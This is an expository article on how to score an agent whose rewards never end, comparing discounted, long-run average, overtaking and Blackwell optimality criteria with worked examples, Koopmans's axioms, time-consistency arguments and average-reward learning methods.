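# How to score an agent over an endless sequence of problems: discounted, average, overtaking and Blackwell criteria

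## Scoring an agent that never stops

In reinforcement learning, operations research and economics, an optimality criterion is a rule for deciding which of two ways of behaving is better, given the rewards each brings. If the behaviour stops after a known number of steps, adding up the rewards usually settles the question. If it goes on forever, the sum is usually infinite or undefined, and there are four main candidates to replace it. The discounted sum gives later rewards less weight. The long-run average divides the running total by the number of steps. Overtaking compares running totals as they grow, and Blackwell optimality requires behaviour to be best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

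Most of the mathematics dates from the 1950s and 1960s. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) traces the discounted sum to Richard Bellman's 1957 work and the average to Ronald Howard's 1960 work, and credits David Blackwell's 1962 paper with connecting the two. Economists faced the same problem in weighing the welfare of endless generations. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) credits the two standard versions of overtaking to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965 and David Gale in 1967.

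### The agent, its rewards and its policy

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a program or a firm. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The endless sequence of rewards, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, is the agent's reward stream. Van Roy's lecture notes *Objectives* (2025) use a queue as an example. The state is the number of customers waiting, the action is a fast or slow mode of service, and the reward is minus the number waiting, so a shorter queue means a higher reward.

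The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the probabilities of the next reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Some researchers find this too restrictive. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) lets the next observation depend on everything the agent has done and seen. The criteria make sense in either setting because they need only reward streams, but many of the theorems about them hold only for finite MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions.

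A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action based on what has happened so far. Because of chance, the same policy can produce many different reward streams. The usual approach is to take the expected reward at each step and score the stream of expected rewards, so comparing policies means comparing these streams.

### Why the plain sum fails

Suppose one agent earns 1 at every step and another earns 2. After n steps their totals are n and 2n, so the second agent's lead grows without limit. Yet both infinite sums are infinity, so a criterion based only on the sum scores the two agents equally. It also gives the same score to 1, 2, 1, 2, … and every other stream of 1s and 2s. Van Roy describes the problem as too little discrimination, because almost everything that looks good at all gets the same score.

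Other streams have no sum, finite or infinite. The running total of 1, −1, 1, −1, … alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles. The plain sum works only if the rewards eventually stop or shrink fast enough. For example, it works for a vendor selling tickets to a concert, since no money comes in after the concert.

### Four replacements

The normalised discounted sum uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay:

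D(r, γ) = (1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The factor (1 − γ) in front makes the weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards, with nearer rewards counting more. A constant stream of 2s, for example, scores 2. The choice of γ also sets an effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that carry most of the weight. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures it as the number of steps after which no more than half of the weight remains, about ln 2 / ln(1/γ). This is 14 steps for γ = 0.95 and 69 for γ = 0.99.

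As γ approaches 1 the weights even out, and the discounted score should approach the plain average. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) relies on this fact to solve average-reward problems by way of discounted ones. The average itself is

A(r) = lim inf of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n, as n → ∞

and it measures how well the agent does per step in the long run. The limit inferior ("lim inf") is the lowest level to which the running average keeps coming back, or keeps coming arbitrarily close, however long one waits. An ordinary limit would be simpler but does not always exist. Hutter gives a stream with a single 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, each run twice as long as the one before. Its running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. The limit inferior gives the cautious answer, 1/3. When a policy's average does settle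 down, the settled value is the policy's gain.

Overtaking does not give a stream a number. It compares two streams, u and v, directly. Stream u is at least as good as v if

lim inf of [(u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (uₙ − vₙ)] ≥ 0, as n → ∞

In words, however small a positive margin we choose, the running total of u eventually stays no more than that margin below the running total of v. If u is at least as good as v but v is not at least as good as u, then u is strictly better. A policy is overtaking optimal if its stream is at least as good as that of every other policy, from every starting state. For some pairs of streams, neither is at least as good as the other, so the overtaking criterion does not rank them.

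The formula is Gale's, which Jonsson and Voorneveld call "catching-up". They reserve "overtaking" for von Weizsäcker's stricter version, in which the running total of u must reach or exceed that of v from some step onward. The two versions differ on streams such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and the same stream delayed by one step, 0, 1/2, 1/4, …. The first is always ahead, but its lead shrinks towards zero and both streams add up to 1. Von Weizsäcker's version ranks the first stream higher, whereas Gale's treats them as equal. Much of the literature on MDPs, including Jonsson's *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems* (2017), uses "overtaking" for Gale's version, and the word has that meaning from here on.

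Blackwell optimality brings the discount factor back but does not commit to any one value of it. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some threshold θ below 1 such that

D(policy's stream, γ) ≥ D(any other policy's stream, γ), for every γ between θ and 1

and this holds from every starting state. A Blackwell optimal policy is one that every sufficiently patient discounter would choose. Blackwell's own abstract, which the online archive Celebratio Mathematica reproduces, describes the method as treating a discount factor of 1 "as a limiting case". Strictly, the definition applies to policies, but the same idea ranks two streams: u beats v if it has the higher discounted score for every γ above some threshold.

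The threshold matters, for example, when an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later, with nothing afterwards. Before normalising, the first option is worth 1 and the second 2γ, so the agent takes the 1 if γ is below 1/2 and waits if γ is above 1/2. Waiting is best for every γ above 1/2, so it is Blackwell optimal and the threshold is 1/2. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) defines this Blackwell threshold in general as the smallest value such that any policy that is best for a single discount factor above it is also Blackwell optimal.

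### Two pairs of streams

Two small comparisons are enough to set the average apart from the other three criteria.

| Criterion | 1, 0, 0, 0, … against 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, … |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised discounted sum | 1 − γ against 0: first is better | 1/(1 + γ) against γ/(1 + γ): first is better |
| Long-run average | 0 against 0: tie | 1/2 against 1/2: tie |
| Overtaking | lead of 1 at every step: first is better | lead of 1, 0, 1, 0, …: first is better |
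| Blackwell comparison | first is better for every γ | first is better for every γ |

In the first pair the agent gets a single reward of 1 and then nothing. After n steps, that reward contributes 1/n to the running average, which goes to zero as n grows. The average would still go to zero if the reward were a million. Jonsson says the standard criticism of the average is that improvements in any finite number of periods don't affect it. Van Roy gives the example of the video game Tetris, where every game that ends has a long-run average of zero, however many rows the player cleared.

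In the second pair, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has rewards on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, with weights 1, γ², γ⁴, …. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ²), and multiplying by (1 − γ) gives a score of 1/(1 + γ). In the other stream, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, every reward comes one step later, so its score is γ times as large. With γ = 0.9 the scores are about 0.526 and 0.474. Under overtaking, the first stream's lead in total reward is 1 after odd steps and 0 after even ones. It never falls below zero, so the first stream is at least as good as the second. The second stream's lead is −1, 0, −1, 0, …, which has a limit inferior of −1, so the second stream is not at least as good as the first.

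It is not obvious whether a criterion should prefer the first of these streams. Both contain infinitely many 1s, equally spaced, and Jonsson and Voorneveld mention several economists who favour rules that would make them equal. There is a short argument against treating them as equal. The second stream is the first with a 0 put in front. If putting the same reward in front of two streams never changes how they rank, and putting one 0 in front of the first stream makes no difference, then putting a second 0 in front should make no difference either. But the first stream with two 0s in front is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which matches the original except that its first reward is 0 instead of 1. Treating the two alternating streams as equal therefore means accepting that losing a reward makes a stream no worse, which is also the average's verdict on the first pair.

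We can keep the average criterion and break ties with a second number, the bias, which is the total by which a policy's early rewards exceed or fall short of its gain. Van Roy computes it by subtracting the gain from each reward, discounting the remainders without normalising, and letting γ approach 1. For 1, 0, 0, 0, … the gain is 0 and the bias is 1. For 1, 0, 1, 0, … the gain is 1/2, the remainders are 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, …, and the bias is 1/4. The delayed stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … has the same gain but a bias of −1/4. The difference of 1/2 between the two biases equals the average of the first stream's cumulative lead over the delayed one, which runs 1, 0, 1, 0, ….

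The same calculation explains how Blackwell's comparison can separate two streams with the same average, although both criteria concern γ near 1. As γ approaches 1, the normalised scores in each pair converge to the same limit, which is 0 in the first pair and 1/2 in the second. The average depends only on that limit. Blackwell's comparison depends on which score is higher at each γ as it approaches 1, and in both pairs the first stream's score stays higher.

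### Policies that change and problems that change

A stationary policy depends only on the current state and is the same at every date. "Use fast service whenever more than five customers are waiting" is stationary. A non-stationary policy also uses the date or the history, as in "use fast service for the first hundred steps and slow service after that". In an MDP, we can reasonably expect stationary policies to be enough, because an agent that returns to the same state faces the same future as before. Van Roy notes that in most contexts of interest a stationary policy is among the best.

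One of his examples of an exception has only a single state. At each step the agent picks a whole number a and receives 1 − 1/a. A stationary policy that always picks 10 averages 0.9, and one that always picks 100 averages 0.99. No stationary policy averages 1, but the policy that picks 1, then 2, then 3 and so on does, because its rewards 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … climb towards 1. Although the available actions and their rewards are the same at every step, only a policy that keeps changing its choice can reach the best possible average.

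This differs from a problem that changes over time, such as a queue at which customers arrive faster every year. In that kind of problem, the probabilities depend on the date, and a policy may have to change just to keep performing well. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2020) classifies such problems by what changes and what drives the change.

Which of the two types a problem belongs to depends partly on what the modeller counts as the state. In Van Roy's concert example, the state includes the time left as well as the number of unsold tickets, so a vendor who turns down cheap sales early and accepts them late is following a stationary policy. If the process never ends, including the date in the state makes the number of states infinite, and the theorems about finite MDPs no longer apply. The two types may also look alike to the agent. Bowling and Elelimy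 draw on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the real world is so much richer than any agent's picture of it that it appears to change unpredictably, whether or not its underlying laws change.

Learning can also keep an agent's behaviour from settling. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "continual reinforcement learning" for settings in which the best agents never stop learning. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning in deployed systems, points out that whether a problem is continual depends on the agent's reachable policies and learning rule as well as the environment, and that changing the reachable policies or the learning rule can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one or the reverse.

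### Four tests

Because the criteria disagree, choosing between them requires a separate standard. One basic test is whether a best policy exists. A finite MDP always has a stationary Blackwell optimal policy, but it may have no overtaking optimal policy. Jonsson calls overtaking "overselective" for this reason, and calls the average "unselective" because it accepts policies that few people would regard as equally good.

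A second test is whether finite losses affect the ranking. Jonsson states this requirement as an axiom: one stream is better than another if it is never worse and is better at some step. The average criterion violates this axiom, and the other three satisfy it.

These two tests can conflict, as the whole-number problem shows. Take the policy that picks 1, 2, 3, … and raise every choice by one, to 2, 3, 4, …. The reward goes up at every step, by 1/2, then 1/6, then 1/12, and the improvements add up to exactly 1. Any other policy can be improved in the same way. Discounting, overtaking and Blackwell optimality all count these improvements, so under them no policy in this problem is best. The policy 1, 2, 3, … can still be optimal under the average criterion, because a finite total improvement leaves the average unchanged. This is a reason not to treat insensitivity to finite losses as purely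 a defect, though the example depends on an unlimited supply of actions.

The third test is whether an agent can learn to meet the criterion. So far the agent has known its MDP, but a real agent often has to learn about it by trying things. Its regret is the reward it gave up compared with some stated alternative, such as the best policy for its actual environment. Hutter's ideal is a learner that eventually performs as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. A fixed discount factor can prevent this. Faced with two slot machines whose payouts it does not know, an agent that discounts may rationally settle on the worse one for good, because the benefit of further trials comes too late to make up for the reward lost in making them. But trying everything is dangerous in a world with traps, which are situations that an agent cannot leave and in which it does permanently worse.

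The last test is whether the agent keeps to its own plan. Hutter describes an agent that at each step k can either wait, for no reward, or collect a one-time reward of (k − 1)/k. Suppose it looks only two steps ahead. Collecting at the next step always gives a slightly larger reward than collecting now, so it plans to wait once and then collect. At the next step the same comparison holds, so it waits again and never carries out its plan. Discounting by a constant factor γ prevents this reversal, because the relative weight of two future dates stays the same as they draw nearer. Hutter shows that weights attached to fixed dates also prevent it. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), for example, the agent keeps to its plans and its effective horizon grows in proportion to its age.

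## The case for discounting future rewards

Discounting is the usual way to score an endless reward stream in economics and computer science, partly because it makes the mathematics easy. Its defenders also argue that it follows from reasonable axioms, that it suits an agent that might stop at any time, and that it keeps an agent from abandoning its plans.

### Finite scores and best policies

If no reward exceeds some bound R, the discounted sum before normalising cannot exceed R + γR + γ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, every stream gets a total between 0 and 100, so any two streams can be compared. Without a bound on rewards, the sum can be infinite. If the rewards double at every step, for example, it is finite only for γ below 1/2.

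Discounting also guarantees a best policy in every finite MDP and supplies a way to find it. Let V(s) be the highest expected discounted total, before normalising, that an agent can get from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. An algorithm called value iteration starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as its next guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For each action, the immediate reward is the same under both guesses, and the discounted expected values of the next state differ by at most γd. The maxima over actions therefore also differ by at most γd, so each pass multiplies the largest gap between the guesses by at most γ. This property, called contraction, ensures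 that every starting guess leads to the same V.

An agent that always takes an action attaining the maximum in the Bellman equation earns V. This policy is stationary because the action depends only on the current state. A policy that also uses the date or the history can't do better. By the Bellman equation, no choice of the first n actions followed by best play is worth more than V. Whatever happens after step n changes the total by at most γⁿ times a fixed amount, and this bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

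The argument needs γ to be below 1. In a problem with one state and a reward of 1 per step, value iteration starting from 0 with γ = 0.9 produces 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. With γ = 1 it produces 1, 2, 3 and so on, growing without bound. The method also gets slower as γ approaches 1. Guaranteeing that the error falls by a factor of 100 takes 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

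Van Roy gives another method, a linear programme, that also finds a best policy that never needs to randomise. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, go beyond MDPs and prove that a best policy exists in any environment with bounded rewards and finitely many actions and observations, even if what happens next depends on the whole history. Their proof covers any discount weights with a finite sum.

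### Koopmans's axioms

These results make discounting convenient, but they don't show that it is a good way to value the future. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans approached that question by placing conditions on preferences: continuity, sensitivity, stationarity, no complementarity between periods, and the existence of a best and a worst stream. From these he derived impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, for broad classes of streams.

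Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version with two central axioms:

- Trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what comes later.
- If two streams begin with the same item, removing it and moving everything else one step earlier doesn't change which stream is better. This is stationarity.

The remaining conditions are more technical. The ranking must be complete and transitive, the first period must be able to affect it, and small changes to a stream must not change it abruptly. Every stream must be exactly as good as some constant stream, and the sufficiently remote future must have little influence. Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that a ranking meets all these conditions exactly when it orders streams by their discounted sums of utility, with a single discount factor between 0 and 1. Utility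 here corresponds to reward.

Stationarity makes the weights geometric. Suppose a ranking gives the steps weights w₁, w₂, w₃, …. Putting the same reward in front of two streams shifts their original rewards from weights w₁, w₂, … to weights w₂, w₃, …. The ranking of every pair of streams can stay the same only if the second list of weights is a multiple of the first, so w₂/w₁ = w₃/w₂ = …. This common ratio is γ, and the condition on the remote future keeps it below 1.

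Koopmans's original proof was flawed because he applied his axioms to every possible stream, which unintentionally forced utility to be bounded. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by ranking only streams with a finite discounted score.

Anyone who prefers another criterion has to reject at least one of these axioms. The long-run average fails the condition that the first period can matter, while overtaking and Blackwell's comparison both fail continuity. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward now to receive a small amount c at every later step. Under both criteria, the trade is worthwhile for any c above zero but a loss at c = 0, so the ranking jumps at zero. A defender of overtaking can reply that it should jump there, because any permanent gain eventually makes up for a one-time loss and a gain of zero never does. A critic of discounting who cares about the far future may therefore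 be glad to reject continuity.

### Discounting as a chance of survival

Another justification gives γ a physical meaning. Suppose that after each step the agent continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. It is certain to receive r₁, receives r₂ with probability γ, and receives r₃ with probability γ². Its expected total, with no discounting at all, is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

which is the discounted sum. Van Roy gets the same result by averaging over lifespans. The agent lasts exactly T steps with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ⁻¹ and then has a total of r₁ + … + r_T. The reward r_k counts in every lifespan of k steps or more, and the probabilities of those lifespans add up to γᵏ⁻¹.

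With γ = 0.99, the mean lifespan is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. The effective horizon of 69 steps is the median lifespan, since the chance of surviving beyond step 69 is just under half.

On this reading, a known 1% chance that a machine will fail at each step is a reason to use a discount factor of 0.99. This applies only if the risk is the same at every step and outside the agent's control. If the agent's actions affect its survival, the modeller should include failure in the MDP as a state with no further rewards. Lattimore and Hutter mention a more general argument that explicit discounting is unnecessary, because the environment can represent both the risks of delay and any preference for early rewards.

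In practice, people often choose γ without any such risk in mind. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, accepts that a constant chance of survival makes geometric weights appropriate, but objects that they introduce an arbitrary time scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed the standard model, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary in a 1937 paper quoted in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019).

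### Keeping to a plan

The best-known argument for geometric weights is that they prevent the kind of reversal that kept the agent with a two-step horizon waiting forever. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied the general problem using the example of a person dividing a fixed stock of consumption over time. If the weight on each date depends on its distance from the present, today's best plan may no longer be best tomorrow, even if everything turns out as expected.

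Lattimore and Hutter give a familiar example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward d days away a weight such as 1/(1 + d), produces this pattern:

| When the agent compares | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 | wait for $110 |
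| Day 30 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 | take $100 |

A geometric discounter compares 100 with 110γ on both days, with both values multiplied by γ³⁰ on day 0. On either day, it waits if γ is above about 0.909 and takes the $100 if γ is below that. Strotz showed that, when the weights depend only on distance from the present, only a constant discount rate always avoids such reversals.

An agent with other weights can still protect itself by committing to a plan, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast, or by choosing only plans that it expects to follow. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that if the changes in an agent's weights from step to step have a small total, it loses little reward by changing its plans. Rounding errors in geometric weights, for example, can't lead to disaster. They add that programs for games like chess often look a fixed number of moves ahead, which is inconsistent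 in principle, but that serious trouble seems rare because most games don't reward endless delay.

Three limits weaken the consistency argument for discounting. Strotz remarked that consistency gives no reason why a person should happen to have geometric weights. Consistency also leaves γ open, since an agent with γ = 0.01 keeps to its plans just as well as one with γ = 0.99. Finally, the uniqueness result covers only weights that depend on distance from the present. Strotz distinguished these from weights attached to calendar dates, which don't change as the date approaches, such as the extra value of champagne on one's birthday.

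### Rewards beyond the horizon

The main objection to discounting is that it can make an agent turn down an enormous long-run gain. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1/2 per step forever and a reward of 0 for 100 steps followed by 1 per step forever. The first stream has a normalised score of 1/2, and the second has a score of γ¹⁰⁰, the share of the total weight that falls after the first 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the second score is about 0.366, so the agent chooses the first stream.

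Without discounting, the delayed stream catches up in total reward at step 200. By step 1,000 it has earned 900 against 500, and its lead keeps growing. A discounting agent prefers it only if γ¹⁰⁰ is above 1/2, so γ must be above about 0.9931. At that threshold the effective horizon is 100 steps.

A larger γ solves this problem, but for every fixed γ below 1, some delay is too long. A delay of 1,000 steps raises the threshold to about 0.99931, and a delay of 10,000 steps raises it to about 0.999931. At γ = 0.99, an agent would prefer a reward of 0.00005 per step starting now to a reward of 1 per step starting after 1,000 steps.

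*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) studies this with a chain of states. The agent can stay at the start for a small reward e per step, or walk H steps without reward to a state that pays 1 per step. Staying scores higher whenever e is greater than γᴴ. Denis sees little reason to stay except laziness, and calls a discount factor "myopic" if it is below the Blackwell threshold.

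Knowing the right γ may not be enough either, because many algorithms guarantee only a policy whose score is close to the best. In the 100-step example with γ = 0.9932, the delayed stream scores 0.505 and the immediate one 0.500. An algorithm that guarantees a score within 0.01 of the best could return either policy, although the delayed one earns twice as much per step in the long run. Setting γ much closer to 1 widens the gap between the scores, but at γ = 0.9999 value iteration needs about 46,000 passes to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error.

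The strength of the objection depends on where γ came from. If the agent has a real 1% chance of stopping at each step, it has only a 37% chance of reaching the higher reward, and taking 1/2 now gives it the larger expected total. If the agent will keep running and someone chose 0.99 for convenience, it is turning down a gain it would have received. Choosing a larger γ works when the designer knows the longest delay that matters. Hutter points out that a general-purpose agent has no such limit, because for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

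### A horizon that grows with age

Hutter's answer is to give each date a fixed weight, as in the scheme mentioned earlier. As the agent ages, it drops the steps that have passed and rescales the remaining weights by a common factor, which doesn't change which plan is best. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is consistent in every environment if and only if its weights at step k are a constant multiple of its weights at step 1 for all dates from k on. Geometric discounting is the special case in which the rescaled weights depend only on how many steps away a reward is.

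If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), we can work out the horizon exactly. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so when we add up the weights from step k onwards, everything cancels except 1/k. Half of that remains at step 2k. An agent at step k therefore has an effective horizon of k steps. Hutter compares this with other choices, and the last column here works out an example of each:

| Discount | Weight of step k | Total weight from step k on | Effective horizon at step k | Example at step 100 |
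|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 | about 450 if m = 1,000 |
| Geometric | γᵏ | γᵏ/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 69 if γ = 0.99 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k | 100 |
| Power, with ε > 0 | 1/k^(1 + ε) | about 1/(ε k^ε) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)k | about 300 if ε = 1/2 |
| Nearly harmonic | 1/(k (ln k)²) | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 10,000 |

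Suppose the agent with quadratic weights can earn 1/2 per step where it is, and can leave at any time for the job that pays nothing for 100 steps and 1 per step after that. If it leaves at step s, its score as seen from step 1 is

½ × (1 − 1/s) + 1/(s + 100)

This is highest at s = 241. The agent plans at the start to collect 1/2 per step for 240 steps and then leave, and it follows this plan. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.99 never leaves, because it faces the same comparison at every step. If the delay is H steps instead of 100, the quadratic agent leaves at about step 2.4H, so it eventually leaves for any finite delay.

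These weights also fit an agent whose chance of stopping after step k is 2/(k + 2), which is 2/3 after the first step but only about 2% after step 100. The longer such an agent has lasted, the more reason it has to plan far ahead. Hutter finds it appealing that no one has to choose a time scale in advance, and compares the agent to people, who at age k usually don't plan for more than about the next k years.

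The growing horizon has drawbacks. The agent's choices depend on its age, so even in a finite MDP the best policy may not be stationary. Two agents in the same state may act differently because one started earlier, and resetting the clock makes an old agent short-sighted again. The ranking also breaks Koopmans's stationarity axiom. At step 1 the agent gives up an immediate reward of 1 only for a reward of more than 3 at step 2, but at step 100 it does so for anything more than 1.02 at step 101. The contraction argument weakens because the factor between neighbouring weights, k/(k + 2), approaches 1. Learning becomes harder in some respects, since the agent must predict further and further ahead, although a growing horizon also gives it more reason to try an untested option.

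The choice of weights is still partly arbitrary. With all the power weights in the table, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, but someone has to choose ε, which determines whether an agent at step 100 looks 100 steps ahead or 300. In the earlier work, Hutter thought that a horizon proportional to age might serve every practical need but was uncomfortable with that limit in theory. He favoured giving step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function, but no program can calculate the weights exactly.

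## The case for the long-run average

Every discounting scheme, even one with a growing horizon, requires someone to choose how quickly the weights fall. The long-run average avoids this choice by counting every step equally, which is how people often judge a system that is meant to keep running. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers should maximise average reward in tasks such as routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature in a data centre.

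Howard studied average reward in known MDPs in 1960, but Schwartz proposed the first reinforcement learning algorithm for it only in 1993. Mahadevan reviewed its variants in 1996. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a leading textbook on reinforcement learning, also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* that most leading algorithms maximise a discounted sum, while the researchers who use them usually report total or average reward. The discounted solution comes close to the best average only if the horizon 1/(1 − γ) is longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how long a policy takes to settle into its usual pattern of visits to states. The mixing time of the best policy can be hard to estimate even when the MDP is known.

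### Gain and the starting state

In a finite MDP, every stationary policy has a gain, its long-run average reward per step, but the gain may depend on the starting state. Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if the agent keeps returning to it and transient if the agent eventually leaves it for good. The recurrent states fall into one or more groups, and an agent that enters a group never leaves it. If there is only one group, the agent ends up there wherever it starts, so the policy has a single gain.

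With two groups, the gain can depend on where the agent starts. Suppose a robot earns 1 per time step upstairs and 0 downstairs, and its policy never uses the stairs. Its gain is 1 if it starts upstairs and 0 if it starts downstairs. A better policy climbs the stairs if the robot starts downstairs, so the best possible gain is 1 from either floor. If the robot can go down the stairs but not up, even the best possible gain depends on where it starts.

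When there is one group, let d(s) be the long-run fraction of time the agent spends in state s. The gain is then the average of the expected immediate rewards r(s), weighted by d(s). For example, *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a cycle of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 on the step from A to B and 0 on the other two steps. The agent spends a third of its time in each state, so the gain is 1.

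### Averaging discounted values over visits

The 2019 paper goes beyond calling the average natural and argues that discounting doesn't properly define a best policy when an agent has to use function approximation. An agent needs function approximation when there are too many states to choose an action for each one separately. It instead uses a compact rule, such as a neural network with a fixed number of parameters, which can't represent every policy.

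Suppose an agent alternates between two states, X and Y, but can't tell them apart and must follow the same rule in both. Action a pays 1 in X and nothing in Y. Action b pays nothing in X and 1.1 in Y. With γ = 0.9, the normalised discounted scores are:

| Policy | Starting in X | Starting in Y | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.50 |
| Always b | 0.521 | 0.579 | 0.55 |

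Under discounting, always choosing a is best from X, and always choosing b is best from Y. Choosing at random between a and b gives scores in between. A discounted optimal policy is usually defined as one that is best from every state, so no policy available to this agent qualifies. The long-run average avoids this problem because the two policies have gains of 0.50 and 0.55 from either starting state.

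We can repair the discounted criterion by weighting the starting states. Naik and colleagues reject weights based on where the agent begins, because these weights give too much importance to early states that the agent may never revisit. They consider weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Here that gives the last column of the table, which matches the gains.

This holds in general. Let V(s) be a policy's expected discounted total from s, before normalising, and let P(s, s′) be the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ under the policy. Then

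V(s) = r(s) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s, s′)V(s′)

Multiply both sides by d(s) and add over all states. The left side becomes W, the average of V over the policy's visits. The immediate rewards add up to the gain g. In the last term, the sum over s of d(s)P(s, s′) equals d(s′), because taking one more step leaves the long-run frequencies unchanged. That term is therefore γW, and so

W = g + γW, which gives W = g/(1 − γ)

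In the three-state cycle with γ = 0.9, the discounted values are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. Their average is 10, which is 1/(1 − 0.9).

Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, γ does not affect the ranking. The policy with the highest average discounted value at γ = 0.999 also has the highest at γ = 0, where V counts only the next reward. Naik and colleagues add that the ranking is also unchanged for any weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum.

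### What the identity leaves open

The choice of γ can still make a difference in practice. Common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the discounted value of each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate in the current state, rather than maximising an average over visits.

Naik and colleagues describe a choice between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose that both routes return to the starting point after five steps and that the 2 arrives on the fifth. The gain, or average reward per step, is then 0.2 for always going left and 0.4 for always going right. An agent that discounts goes right only if 2γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.84. With γ = 0.8, the discounted total from the starting point is 1.49 for always going left and 1.22 for always going right. If the discounted totals are instead averaged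 over all the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them, they are 1 for left and 2 for right. Going right does better on this average because the agent spends time in states where the reward of 2 is close.

A defender of discounting can fairly reply that the weights in the identity depend on the policy, so a policy gets credit for taking the agent to good states, however long it takes to reach them. Discounting is meant to give less weight to such distant benefits. If the agent has a real chance of stopping at each step, its designer should weight states by how likely it is to start in them. Those weights are the same for every policy, so each policy gets a single score and the optimisation problem is well defined, even with function approximation. Naik and colleagues accept that fixed weights can be useful in some applications, but regard this as a different problem from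 the continuing one. Their title is therefore too strong as a claim about every discounted objective.

Dewanto and Gallagher add two practical advantages of discounting to the contraction property. Its theory applies no matter how many closed groups a policy has, whereas average-reward methods often have to assume that there is only one. A smaller γ can also make estimates less noisy, though less accurate on average. Both are reasons to use γ as a setting of an algorithm. Naik and colleagues don't rule out that use, but they object to letting γ define the goal.

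### Learning without a large constant

The gain alone can't tell an agent what to do next. As *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes, the average carries no information about which states are better than others. Average-reward algorithms therefore also estimate relative values h(s), which satisfy

h(s) = r(s) − g + sum over s′ of P(s, s′)h(s′)

After each step, a typical algorithm takes the reward, subtracts its estimate of g, adds the relative value of the new state, and subtracts the relative value of the old one. It uses the result to correct its estimates of g and the relative values. Adding the same constant to every h(s) leaves the equation true, so some algorithms fix h(s) at zero for one state.

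For γ close to 1, discounted values are approximately g/(1 − γ) + h(s). In the three-state cycle with γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting 100 leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, close to the relative values of 1, −1 and 0. The 100 doesn't affect which state is better, but an ordinary learner has to estimate it separately for each state. An error of 2% in one estimate can hide the difference between A and B.

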